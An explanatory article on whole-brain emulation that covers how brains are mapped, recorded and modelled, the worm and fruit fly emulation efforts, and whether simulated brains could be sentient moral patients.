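# Whole-brain emulation and the moral status of simulated brains

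## What is whole-brain emulation, and what does it mean for a simulated brain to matter morally?

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy works as the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, propose scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. The model should then behave in essentially the same way as the original. People informally call this "uploading", usually when they are talking about a human. Nobody has yet done it for a human or any other mammal. Work is most advanced on small animals, chiefly the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate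 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, though they warn that the number is hard to determine.

Neuroscientists could use a whole-brain emulation to run fully controlled experiments, and clinicians could use one to test treatments. Others hope for a backup copy of themselves, or for AI systems with an architecture like our own. But if an emulation worked as the brain does, it might also feel something, and painful experiments on it would then raise some of the same moral questions as painful experiments on an animal.

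Brains process information largely through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals along thin branches. When a neuron fires, it produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts around a millisecond and travels to the synapses at the far end of the cell, where it meets other neurons. At most synapses, the neuron then releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of neurons respond. Dopamine is one example.

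A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. It is indispensable for emulation but leaves a great deal out. As 许 (2026) explains in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news report on fruit fly research, a connectome shows how a nervous system is organized but not how it operates.

### Simulating a brain and emulating one

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing the original machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them.

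They also give a formal version, which treats the brain as a system with a state x(t). A rule f uses the current state and some input I to update the state from one moment to the next, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule g turns the state into an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

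Probably no brain model could pass even the first of these tests if it were applied strictly. A system of just three neurons can be chaotic, so two copies that start in almost the same state will diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this weaker standard, the copy may behave differently from the original, as long as the original might have behaved that way.

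Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the internal state of the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

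Usage of "simulation" and "emulation" varies a little. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats an emulation as one kind of simulation, which is the more convenient usage. "Simulation" then covers any computer model of all or part of a brain, whatever its internal workings. "Whole-brain emulation" is narrower and means a model that reproduces the internal workings of nearly all of a brain at a stated level of detail.

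How much does a model need before it earns the narrower name? Zanichelli and colleagues propose five minimum criteria:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types, since neurons that excite their neighbors and neurons that inhibit them have opposite effects.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which ignore the cell's shape and treat it as a single spot. A common example is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold.
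- It operates on the timescale of spikes.

The report's website defines "whole brain" as at least 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume, but the full text of the report requires only 90 percent of neurons and sets no condition on volume. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a complete emulation of a fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. An adult fly has about 140,000 neurons, so the emulation would cover roughly 90 percent of them, close to the looser threshold but short of the stricter one.

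A model could also meet all five minimum criteria and still predict the animal's neural activity badly. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as a quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match a biological reference. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, adding connections that grow and disappear with experience, neurons divided into many compartments, cells other than neurons, interacting neuromodulators, and a virtual body for the brain to control. He judges that no existing model should count as fully biologically accurate.

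### Levels of detail

The definition of emulation refers to a "stated level of detail", and much of the difficulty is in choosing that level. A model could track anything from whole brain regions to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at a workshop the institute held in Oxford in May 2007. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds something.

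| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, with the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds firing properties, firing states and changing synapses |
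| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the location of those units and the cell's internal geometry |
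| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the positions of molecules and their random behavior |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The finer levels, further down the table, need far more computing power, perhaps an impossible amount at level 11. But they require less understanding of how the brain works, because the physics of molecules is better known than the computations a brain region carries out. A level 1 program might need little computing power, but no one knows how to write it.

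Whether a brain emulation can work without simulating individual atoms depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behavior is insensitive to its small-scale details. One can predict a computer's logic operations without tracking its electric currents, but predicting the large-scale behavior of a turbulent fluid requires simulating the small scale too. If brains resemble computers in this respect, an emulation can stop at some intermediate level and replace everything finer with a simple approximation. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists.

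In an informal poll, the workshop's participants appeared to agree on levels 4 to 6, between spiking networks and the chemistry inside cells. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything neurons contribute to computation would probably take level 6 or finer. The poll was an informal one of invited experts in 2007, so it is evidence of little beyond what informed people expected. The five minimum criteria of 2025 require at least about level 4, the coarsest level in the workshop's consensus range.

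### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom have a scale for the results of modeling a brain, separate from the level of detail in the model. The first three criteria on this scale describe steps that come before an emulation. Criterion 1a is a parts list, an inventory of the objects in the brain at a given size, with their properties and interactions. Criterion 1b is a complete three-dimensional scan. Combining the two gives a brain database, criterion 2.

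A functional brain emulation (criterion 3) uses the database to produce a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. A species-generic emulation (4) produces the full range of behavior and learning typical of the species. An individual emulation (5) has activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and keeps most of the original's memories and skills. For a pet, the test would be whether someone who knew the animal could recognize it in the emulation.

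The top level has three criteria, which Sandberg and Bostrom include "for completeness" but do not pursue. A copy meets 6a if it can fill a social role, for example by doing all the tasks of a normal human job. It meets 6b if it has the same kind of subjective experiences that the original brain would have had. It meets 6c if it is a continuation of the original person, so that someone about to be scanned would have reason to care about the copy's future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another, or whether a copy that succeeds at 4 and 5 would also meet them.

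### Sentience and moral patients

Criterion 6b raises ethical questions. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, fear and comfort. It differs from intelligence, since a program may play chess very well without having any such experiences. Sentience also requires less than 6b does. A flawed copy of a mouse might fail 6b because its experiences are quite unlike those of the original mouse, but still be in pain.

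A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Harm to a dog counts even if nobody owns the dog, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs the owner because the car has no interests of its own. Moral patients need not be moral agents, who can be held responsible for what they do. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Many philosophers think sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, because a creature that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. Whether something without sentience could also qualify is more contentious. For a simulated brain to matter morally is for it to be a moral patient, and the most direct reason to think it is one would be that it is sentient.

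The technical literature mostly avoids the question of moral status. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop avoided ethics and theory of mind, and Zanichelli and colleagues exclude ethics and consciousness from their report. Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, do address it, writing that an emulated human would have sensations and self-awareness and might have a claim to human rights. But they adopt the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and decline to answer its critics, so their claim is a starting assumption and doesn't provide evidence that emulations would feel anything.

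### Fidelity and complexity

The kind of brain a simulation copies and the accuracy of the copy can each make the simulation seem a more serious candidate for moral status.

Complexity is how elaborate the original brain is in its size, structure and abilities. Neuron counts are a rough guide to it at best. Zanichelli and colleagues list about 300 neurons for *C. elegans*, 100,000 for a larval zebrafish, 140,000 for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion, about three times the human number, but few people would conclude that an elephant's mind is three times as elaborate as a human's.

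Fidelity is how closely the model matches the particular brain it copies. Linssen and Koene define it as a measure of how well the model's behavior corresponds to that of the original individual, and they argue that no single number captures it easily. Too many choices affect it. If the software that traces neurons misses some synapses, the copy may lose memories. If the simulation advances in coarser time steps, it needs less computation but is less accurate. It is unclear in advance whether a modeler should use extra computing power for more compartments per neuron or for more precise numbers.

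Fidelity also differs from level of detail. Linssen and Koene expect more detailed mechanistic models to predict better, other things being equal. But a level 5 model, with ion channels in every cell, would still be wrong if its builders guessed the values.

Complexity and fidelity can vary independently. A near-perfect copy of one fruit fly would have very high fidelity but low complexity compared with a mammal. It would have every synapse in place, working neuromodulators, and a virtual body in which it walked, groomed and courted just as that fly did. The idea is coherent, though existing fly models fall well short of such a copy.

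Researchers have already built a crude model with more neurons than the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as the whole human brain has. The researchers had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the realistic number. The project modeled a brain as complex as any known, but with low fidelity. By the 2025 criteria, the result is a simulation and not an emulation because it lacks an accurate connectome.

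Whether the digital fly or the Fudan network has the better claim to moral concern depends on which brains can be sentient and how closely a model must reproduce them. Someone who believes that only primate-like brains can be sentient may dismiss the digital fly even if it is a perfect copy, because on this view the living fly felt nothing. Someone who believes that flies are sentient, but that a model must reproduce a brain's workings closely to share its feelings, will worry about the digital fly but not the Fudan network. "Primate-like" is also ambiguous. The network is modeled on a primate brain and has as many neurons as one, but whether it works like one in the ways that matter for feeling depends on how faithful the model is.

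## How is a brain turned into a running program?

The Fudan team had the computing power for a human-sized network but no human connectome, the map of a brain's wiring that any emulation has to start with. An emulation also requires recordings of activity in living brains, and equations that turn the wiring and recordings into a program. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, so recordings from the same animal have to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets with both wiring and activity from one individual as exceptionally rare.

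### Mapping the wiring

As the animal dies, technicians flush its brain with chemicals that preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and stain it, often with a heavy metal such as osmium, so that the cell membranes stand out. They need images that show synapses, which are 200 to 800 nanometers wide, and even the thinnest axons (the branches that carry a neuron's output), which are about 50 nanometers across. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate features closer together than about 250 nanometers. Specialists usually ask for images in which each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, measures 10 to 20 nanometers on a side.

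Electron microscopes reach that resolution, and nearly all existing connectomes come from them. Some laboratories cut the brain into sections 30 to 100 nanometers thick and image each one. Others image the exposed face of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer, and repeat.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue before imaging it. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly, typically by a factor of 4 to 16. At 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometer axon becomes 800 nanometers wide, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Researchers can also label particular proteins to identify types of synapse, whereas electron microscopy shows shapes very well but little of the chemistry.

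The next step is to trace each neuron through the images. In the 1980s John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced every neuron of *C. elegans* by hand, combining images from several worms. Today software aligns the images, and neural networks group the voxels into cells. The software can break one neuron into pieces (a split error) or join two neurons into one (a merge error). A split can leave a neuron without many of its synapses, and a merge gives it synapses that belong to another cell. An axon one millimeter long, imaged in 20-nanometer steps, passes through 50,000 images, and a single wrong link can attach its far end to the wrong neuron. People therefore check and correct the tracing, and this proofreading is still the slowest and most expensive part of the work.

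### From a map to a matrix

Modelers store the finished map as a matrix, a table with one row and one column for every neuron. The entry s_ji is the number of synapses that neuron j makes onto neuron i. The counts alone don't distinguish a connection that excites its target from one that inhibits it, so modelers add a plus or minus sign according to the chemical that neuron j releases. Here is such a matrix for three imaginary neurons, where A and C excite their targets and B inhibits its targets:

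| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| from B | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| from C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly using a matrix of the connections between them. The matrix has about 16 billion entries, but the connectome contains around 50 million synapses, so at least 99.7 percent of the entries are zero.

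They took the signs from software that predicts the transmitter at each synapse. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and treated all the others as excitatory. The others included the 7 percent or so that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, neuromodulators whose effects aren't simply excitatory or inhibitory.

Glutamate is a weak point in this scheme because it can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and about 24 percent of the neurons appear to use it. When the researchers reran the model with glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed the feeding circuit. In one set of tests, the false positive rate rose from 1 percent to 16 percent. A wrong assumption about one chemical can reverse the effect of many synapses, even when they have been traced correctly.

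### Recording a living brain

Researchers need living animals to learn how neurons behave as well as how they connect. The usual large-scale method is calcium imaging. Biologists engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. Microscopes can follow very many cells this way, but they typically take 1 to 30 images a second, which is often too slow to distinguish individual spikes. Electrodes detect every spike, but only from the few hundred or few thousand cells near the probe. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution.

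Recording neurons' activity is often not enough to show which ones influence each other, because two neurons that become active together may both be responding to a third. To test for influence, biologists can use optogenetics. They give neurons a light-sensitive protein, switch chosen cells on or off with light, and check whether activity changes in other cells. If it does, the chosen cells influence the others, though the influence may pass through intermediate cells.

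### Making the neurons fire

The matrix becomes a running model once each neuron has an equation. Shiu and colleagues used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest that produces spikes. For each neuron i:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

g_i → g_i + w_ji, whenever a spike arrives from neuron j

Here t is time and v_i is the neuron's membrane voltage, the electrical difference between its inside and outside. V_rest is the voltage it returns to without input, −52 millivolts (mV). g_i is the effect of recent synaptic input on the voltage. Shiu and colleagues call it a conductance, but in these equations it has units of millivolts. T is the membrane time constant, which sets how slowly the voltage responds. It equals the membrane's capacitance times its resistance, or 20 milliseconds (ms). g_i decays with its own time constant τ, 5 ms.

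The connection weight w_ji is the signed synapse count from the matrix multiplied by W_syn, the strength of a single synapse (0.275 mV). A spike takes 1.8 ms to affect its target. If v_i reaches the threshold of −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage resets to −52 mV, where it stays for 2.2 ms.

Many more than 26 excitatory synapses must fire together to make a resting neuron spike. The voltage v has to rise 7 mV, from −52 to −45 mV, and 26 synapses would be enough if each spike added 0.275 mV directly to v. Each spike instead adds 0.275 mV to the synaptic input g. The voltage climbs toward g with a time constant of 20 ms, but g decays with a time constant of 5 ms, so most of the input is gone before the voltage can fully respond.

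Solving the two equations for n synapses that deliver their input at time zero gives

v(t) − V_rest = n × W_syn × [τ / (T − τ)] × (e^(−t/T) − e^(−t/τ))

The fraction τ / (T − τ) is 5/15, or one third. The voltage peaks at t = [Tτ / (T − τ)] × ln(T/τ), about 9.2 ms after the input arrives. The difference between the two exponentials is then about 0.630 − 0.157 = 0.473, and a third of that is 0.1575. One synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.275 × 0.1575, or about 0.043 mV. Dividing 7 mV by the unrounded figure gives 161.6, so it takes 162 synapses, more than six times the number that plain division gives.

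Repeated firing makes the threshold easier to reach because new input arrives before the old input has faded. In the fly model, a group of sensory neurons that respond to vibrations of the antenna makes 103 synapses onto a neuron called aBN1. If all 103 synapses were activated once at the same time, aBN1's voltage would rise by only about 4.5 mV and it would not fire. But if the sensory neurons fire steadily at r spikes per second, aBN1's voltage averages n × W_syn × r × τ above rest. With 103 synapses, this average reaches the 7 mV threshold at about 49 spikes per second.

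Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more elaborate model in 1952, which represents the sodium and potassium channels that produce a spike. Multi-compartment models add detail by dividing the cell into connected segments, so that one branch can have a different voltage from another. In estimates collected by Zanichelli and colleagues, an integrate-and-fire neuron needs as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, while a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. More detailed models also have more unknown constants, which a connectome doesn't supply.

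### What the wiring leaves out

Even in the simple fly model, none of the constants in the worked example came from the connectome. Shiu and colleagues took all but W_syn from earlier experiments and models. They tuned W_syn so that a strong sugar signal would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. They gave the same constants to every neuron in the brain.

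Real synapses differ in strength, and counting them is only a rough substitute for measuring their strength. Better images could help. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex. Delays also vary between connections, but the fly model gives every connection the same delay of 1.8 ms.

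Ion channels are a bigger gap in the data, because standard electron microscopy reveals very little about them. These pores let charged atoms in and out of a neuron, and their types and numbers affect how easily it fires and in what pattern, so two neurons with identical inputs can respond quite differently. Standard electron microscopy also tends to miss gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells about 2 nanometers apart, so the fly model has none.

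A connectome also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators and hormones. Neurons release some of these chemicals into the surrounding fluid instead of across a synapse, and they drift to any cell with a matching receptor. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, often work this way. A neuron called Usnea matters for feeding in real flies but not in Shiu and colleagues' model, and they suspected that a peptide explained the difference. When they disabled a gene for processing peptides only in Usnea neurons, the flies behaved much as if those neurons had been silenced.

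A connectome records a brain's wiring at a single moment. Living synapses can change within minutes, and neurons' branches grow and retract over days or weeks. The wiring may hold traces of what an animal has learned, but it doesn't contain the rules by which the animal would learn anything else. The fly model's weights never change during a run, so the model cannot form a memory.

All this may not matter much for some questions, since the fly model agreed with experiment on 91 percent of the 164 predictions that could be checked. The worm is a harder test.

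### Testing anatomy against a living worm

*C. elegans* has the most mature connectome of any animal, so if anatomy alone could predict neural activity in any animal, it should do so in this worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) by stimulating neurons one at a time and measuring how other neurons in the head responded.

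Researchers engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-activated protein, a calcium indicator, and colored markers that identify each cell. They immobilized each worm, kept it awake, and recorded it for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated a single neuron for a fraction of a second. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6 percent) passed a strict statistical test for a connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

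A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so comparing these responses directly with synapse counts would have been a poor test of the anatomy. The researchers instead built a model from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory and making common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the model's neurons one by one and compared the simulated responses with the real ones.

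The anatomy was somewhat informative. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to influence each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predicted responses matched the measured ones poorly. The model's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

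The researchers tested whether the mismatch came only from the strengths and signs they had assigned to the synapses. They fitted these values to the measurements, allowing only connections found in the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor.

Some mutant worms lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release peptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. Anatomy predicted these mutants' activity better than it predicted normal worms' activity, though still not well. So at least part of the mismatch between anatomy and activity in normal worms came from signals that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

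The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only through this kind of signalling. These signals travelled about as fast as the others, although biologists had mostly thought of peptides as slow background influences.

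The result may be limited in several ways. The anatomical model included guesses about timing and other properties, and wrong guesses would also produce a mismatch. The engineered worms were sluggish, so their brains may not have worked quite normally. Peptides spread by diffusion, which suits an animal a millimeter long but may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain. But some of the discrepancy doesn't depend on the model, because many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection in the recordings.

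The fly model probably did so well because its tests were easier. Most of them checked whether a neuron responds at all, or whether it can trigger or block a simple movement, in circuits that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle. The worm test was about how strongly each neuron responds to each other neuron throughout the head. Wiring seems to show fairly well which cells take part in a reflex, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the brain's activity. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly in circuits that depend heavily on neuromodulators or on signals outside synapses.

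### Filling in the unknown values

Modelers have two main ways to find the values that anatomy doesn't provide. They can adjust the model until its activity matches recordings from real animals, or they can train it until it does something the animal does.

Researchers used to fit models to recordings by hand, a few constants at a time. They now use automated searches, including gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI, which repeatedly adjusts every constant in the direction that reduces the error. With good data, fitting can recover how strongly one neuron drives another, in which direction, and how quickly. Recordings made while researchers stimulate particular cells are much more useful than passive ones, because stimulation pushes the circuit into states it wouldn't otherwise enter.

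A model fitted to recordings can also predict activity without a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the mouse visual cortex that Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Wang's team trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons while mice watched films. The network could predict how those neurons would respond to new visual stimuli. By the definitions given earlier, this is a simulation rather than an emulation, because the network's internal connections don't reproduce those in the mouse's brain.

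Researchers have also run experiments on fitted models of *C. elegans*. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes a model fitted to whole-brain recordings. The researchers artificially activated the neurons AVEL and AVER in the model and simulated the effect on another neuron, AVAR. Randi and colleagues had stimulated AVER in living worms and seen AVAR respond, so this kind of virtual experiment can be checked against a real one.

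Fitting cannot guarantee that the recovered values are the real ones, because quite different combinations of constants can produce nearly the same activity. A neuron that stayed silent throughout the recording also provides little information about its constants. If a peptide carries the signal from one cell to another but the model contains only synapses, the fit may strengthen some synaptic route to compensate. The model then reproduces the recorded activity through the wrong mechanism, and may fail when the animal's state changes. Fitting without the constraint of known biology also takes a lot of data. An analysis by Simeon and colleagues (2024), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that highly predictive models of even the worm would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist.

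Training a model on a task requires no recordings of neural activity at first. In one version, modelers keep the connectome's pattern of connections and let other values, such as synaptic strengths, change. They then use gradient descent to improve the network's performance on a task, such as detecting which way an image is moving. If evolution shaped the real circuit for the same task, the trained values may be close to the real ones. The modelers can then compare the activity of the model's neurons with recordings not used in training.

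Training a model to perform a task can suggest what a neuron does even if nobody has ever recorded from it. But Shiu and colleagues point out that this requires a clearly defined task and usually many more free values than their own model, which has only one. They mention a task-trained model with 734. The chosen task may also be wrong or too narrow, and values that don't affect performance remain arbitrary. Training on a task that any healthy fly can do also won't reveal what one particular fly has learned. That may not matter for a species-generic emulation, but an emulation of an individual would need measurements from that individual.

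### Adding a body and testing the result

Shiu and colleagues' model had no body. The researchers fed randomly timed spikes into its sensory neurons and recorded the firing of its motor neurons. To give such a model a body, engineers have to convert its motor activity into movement in a real or virtual world, and convert events in that world, including the effects of the movement, into sensory spikes. Physics programs such as MuJoCo can simulate a virtual body's joints and its contact with the ground.

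People disagree about how closely the simulated body must match the original. Movement skills develop in a body with particular limbs and muscles, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect the brain. But people who lose limbs or rely on an implant to hear remain recognizably themselves, so an approximate body might be enough if the emulated brain can adapt to it.

A simulated body also makes the model's behavior easier to misread. If the software that moves the legs already contains a walking program, the virtual animal may walk well regardless of what the brain model is doing.

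For this reason, behavior alone is a weak test. Zador and colleagues (2023) have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from the real animal's. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that it could pass even if its internal activity were wrong. A benchmark called ZAPBench tests predictions of neural activity directly. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and is scored on its forecast of the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. Since a model could do well at this by learning statistical patterns without reproducing their causes, interventions are a valuable further check. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* includes one for a small group of worm neurons. The researchers stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the resulting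 map of responses with the one that Randi and colleagues had measured in living worms.

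## How far have emulations of worms and flies got?

An adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, which makes the worm the obvious animal to emulate first. Four decades later, some simulated worms crawl and some find their way to food, but no model reproduces the animal's full range of behavior from its full nervous system. Models of the fruit fly, which has more than 400 times as many neurons, are now more advanced than worm models in some respects.

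### The worm

Like other connectomes, the 1986 map gave little indication of the sign or strength of most synapses. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes; their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so modelers couldn't simply use the standard spiking equations. The cells are also so small that few laboratories have recorded from them with electrodes. Researchers couldn't image activity across much of the worm's head until the 2010s. Randi and colleagues published their atlas of how signals travel between the worm's neurons in 2023, 37 years after the wiring map.

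Methods for mapping neurons have improved much more than methods for recording their activity. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development. They estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The best recordings of activity capture about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes or hours.

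OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers launched in 2011, set out to simulate the worm cell by cell. Its programmers wrote software that uses the connectome to simulate a network of all 302 neurons, with a choice of neuron models ranging from integrate-and-fire to more detailed ones. Separate software simulates the worm's soft body, its muscles and the fluid around it. The simulated body wriggles convincingly when waves of activation pass down its muscles, but in the early demonstrations the programmers supplied those waves themselves. The project has given other researchers plenty of reusable software and data, but it has not yet produced a simulated worm that uses the whole network to sense its surroundings and respond to them.

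Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, got closer to that with a narrower model. They simulated 136 of the worm's neurons, chosen for their role in sensing and movement, and divided each one into many compartments. They adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. Then they put the network in a simulated body, where it sensed an attractive chemical and steered toward it along a zigzag path, as real worms do.

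This is a closed loop from sensation to movement and back, but it covers one kind of behavior and fewer than half the neurons. Fitting correlations also constrains a model only weakly, and comparing it with the 2023 atlas would be a stricter test.

### A fly brain on its own

Fly modelers have a large advantage in testing their models. Biologists know what many of the fly's cell types do and can use genetic tools to switch a chosen type on or off in a living animal, so modelers can check their predictions one cell type at a time.

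Shiu and colleagues relied on this when they tested the integrate-and-fire model described earlier. They chose two behaviors, extending the proboscis to feed and grooming the antennae, because biologists already knew the main neurons involved. The model's neurons don't fire without input, so they began each experiment by stimulating a group of sensory neurons. They ran each experiment 30 times. Each run simulated one second and took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

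When the researchers drove the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head at 10 spikes per second, 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded. At 200 spikes per second, 455 did, including MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The MN9 on the opposite side of the brain fired more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis toward food. The response depended on the wiring. Sugar input at 100 spikes per second fired MN9 in every simulation with the measured connection weights, but in only 1 out of 100 after the researchers shuffled the weights.

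The researchers then switched on each of the 200 most responsive neurons by itself to see whether it could make MN9 fire. They also silenced each one in turn during sugar input to see whether MN9's firing depended on it. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could trigger MN9, and 14 of these were also necessary. Earlier laboratory work had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could make MN9 fire. Living flies need five of the ten to start feeding, and three of those five met the researchers' criterion for necessity in the model.

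The largest check was a screen of 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The researchers used optogenetics to activate each type in ten living flies and recorded whether the proboscis lifted, without knowing which type they were activating. These are the results, with each type driven at 50 spikes per second in the model:

| | Proboscis lifted in living flies | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
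| Model predicted lifting | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most types do nothing to the proboscis. Always guessing "no lifting" would have been right for 92 types, or 87 percent. The model's predictions of lifting are more informative. It found 10 of the 14 types that lift the proboscis and wrongly predicted lifting for only one other type.

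Press reports have given the model's accuracy as both 91 and 95 percent. The 91 percent is the paper's overall figure for its 164 testable predictions. The 95 percent may come from the screen alone, though the paper doesn't give it as a result. Without the screen, accuracy falls to 84 percent, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. The 84 percent is probably the fairest summary, since these predictions were more evenly split.

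Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Biologists had suggested that a group of taste neurons named after the receptor Ir94e helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9. When the researchers activated them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still extended it to strong sugar, as the model had predicted. In tests with water, the researchers silenced six neurons that the model had identified as necessary for drinking, and silencing five of them reduced the response.

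The neuron aBN1, from the earlier worked example, triggers grooming. It receives 103 synapses from the vibration-sensitive group of antennal neurons and 78 from a second group, called JO-F. In the model, only the vibration-sensitive group strongly excited aBN1, although the map might lead a reader to expect that both would. Calcium imaging in living flies showed the same result. In the model, three inhibitory neurons seem to cancel the JO-F signal, but nobody has yet checked this in a fly.

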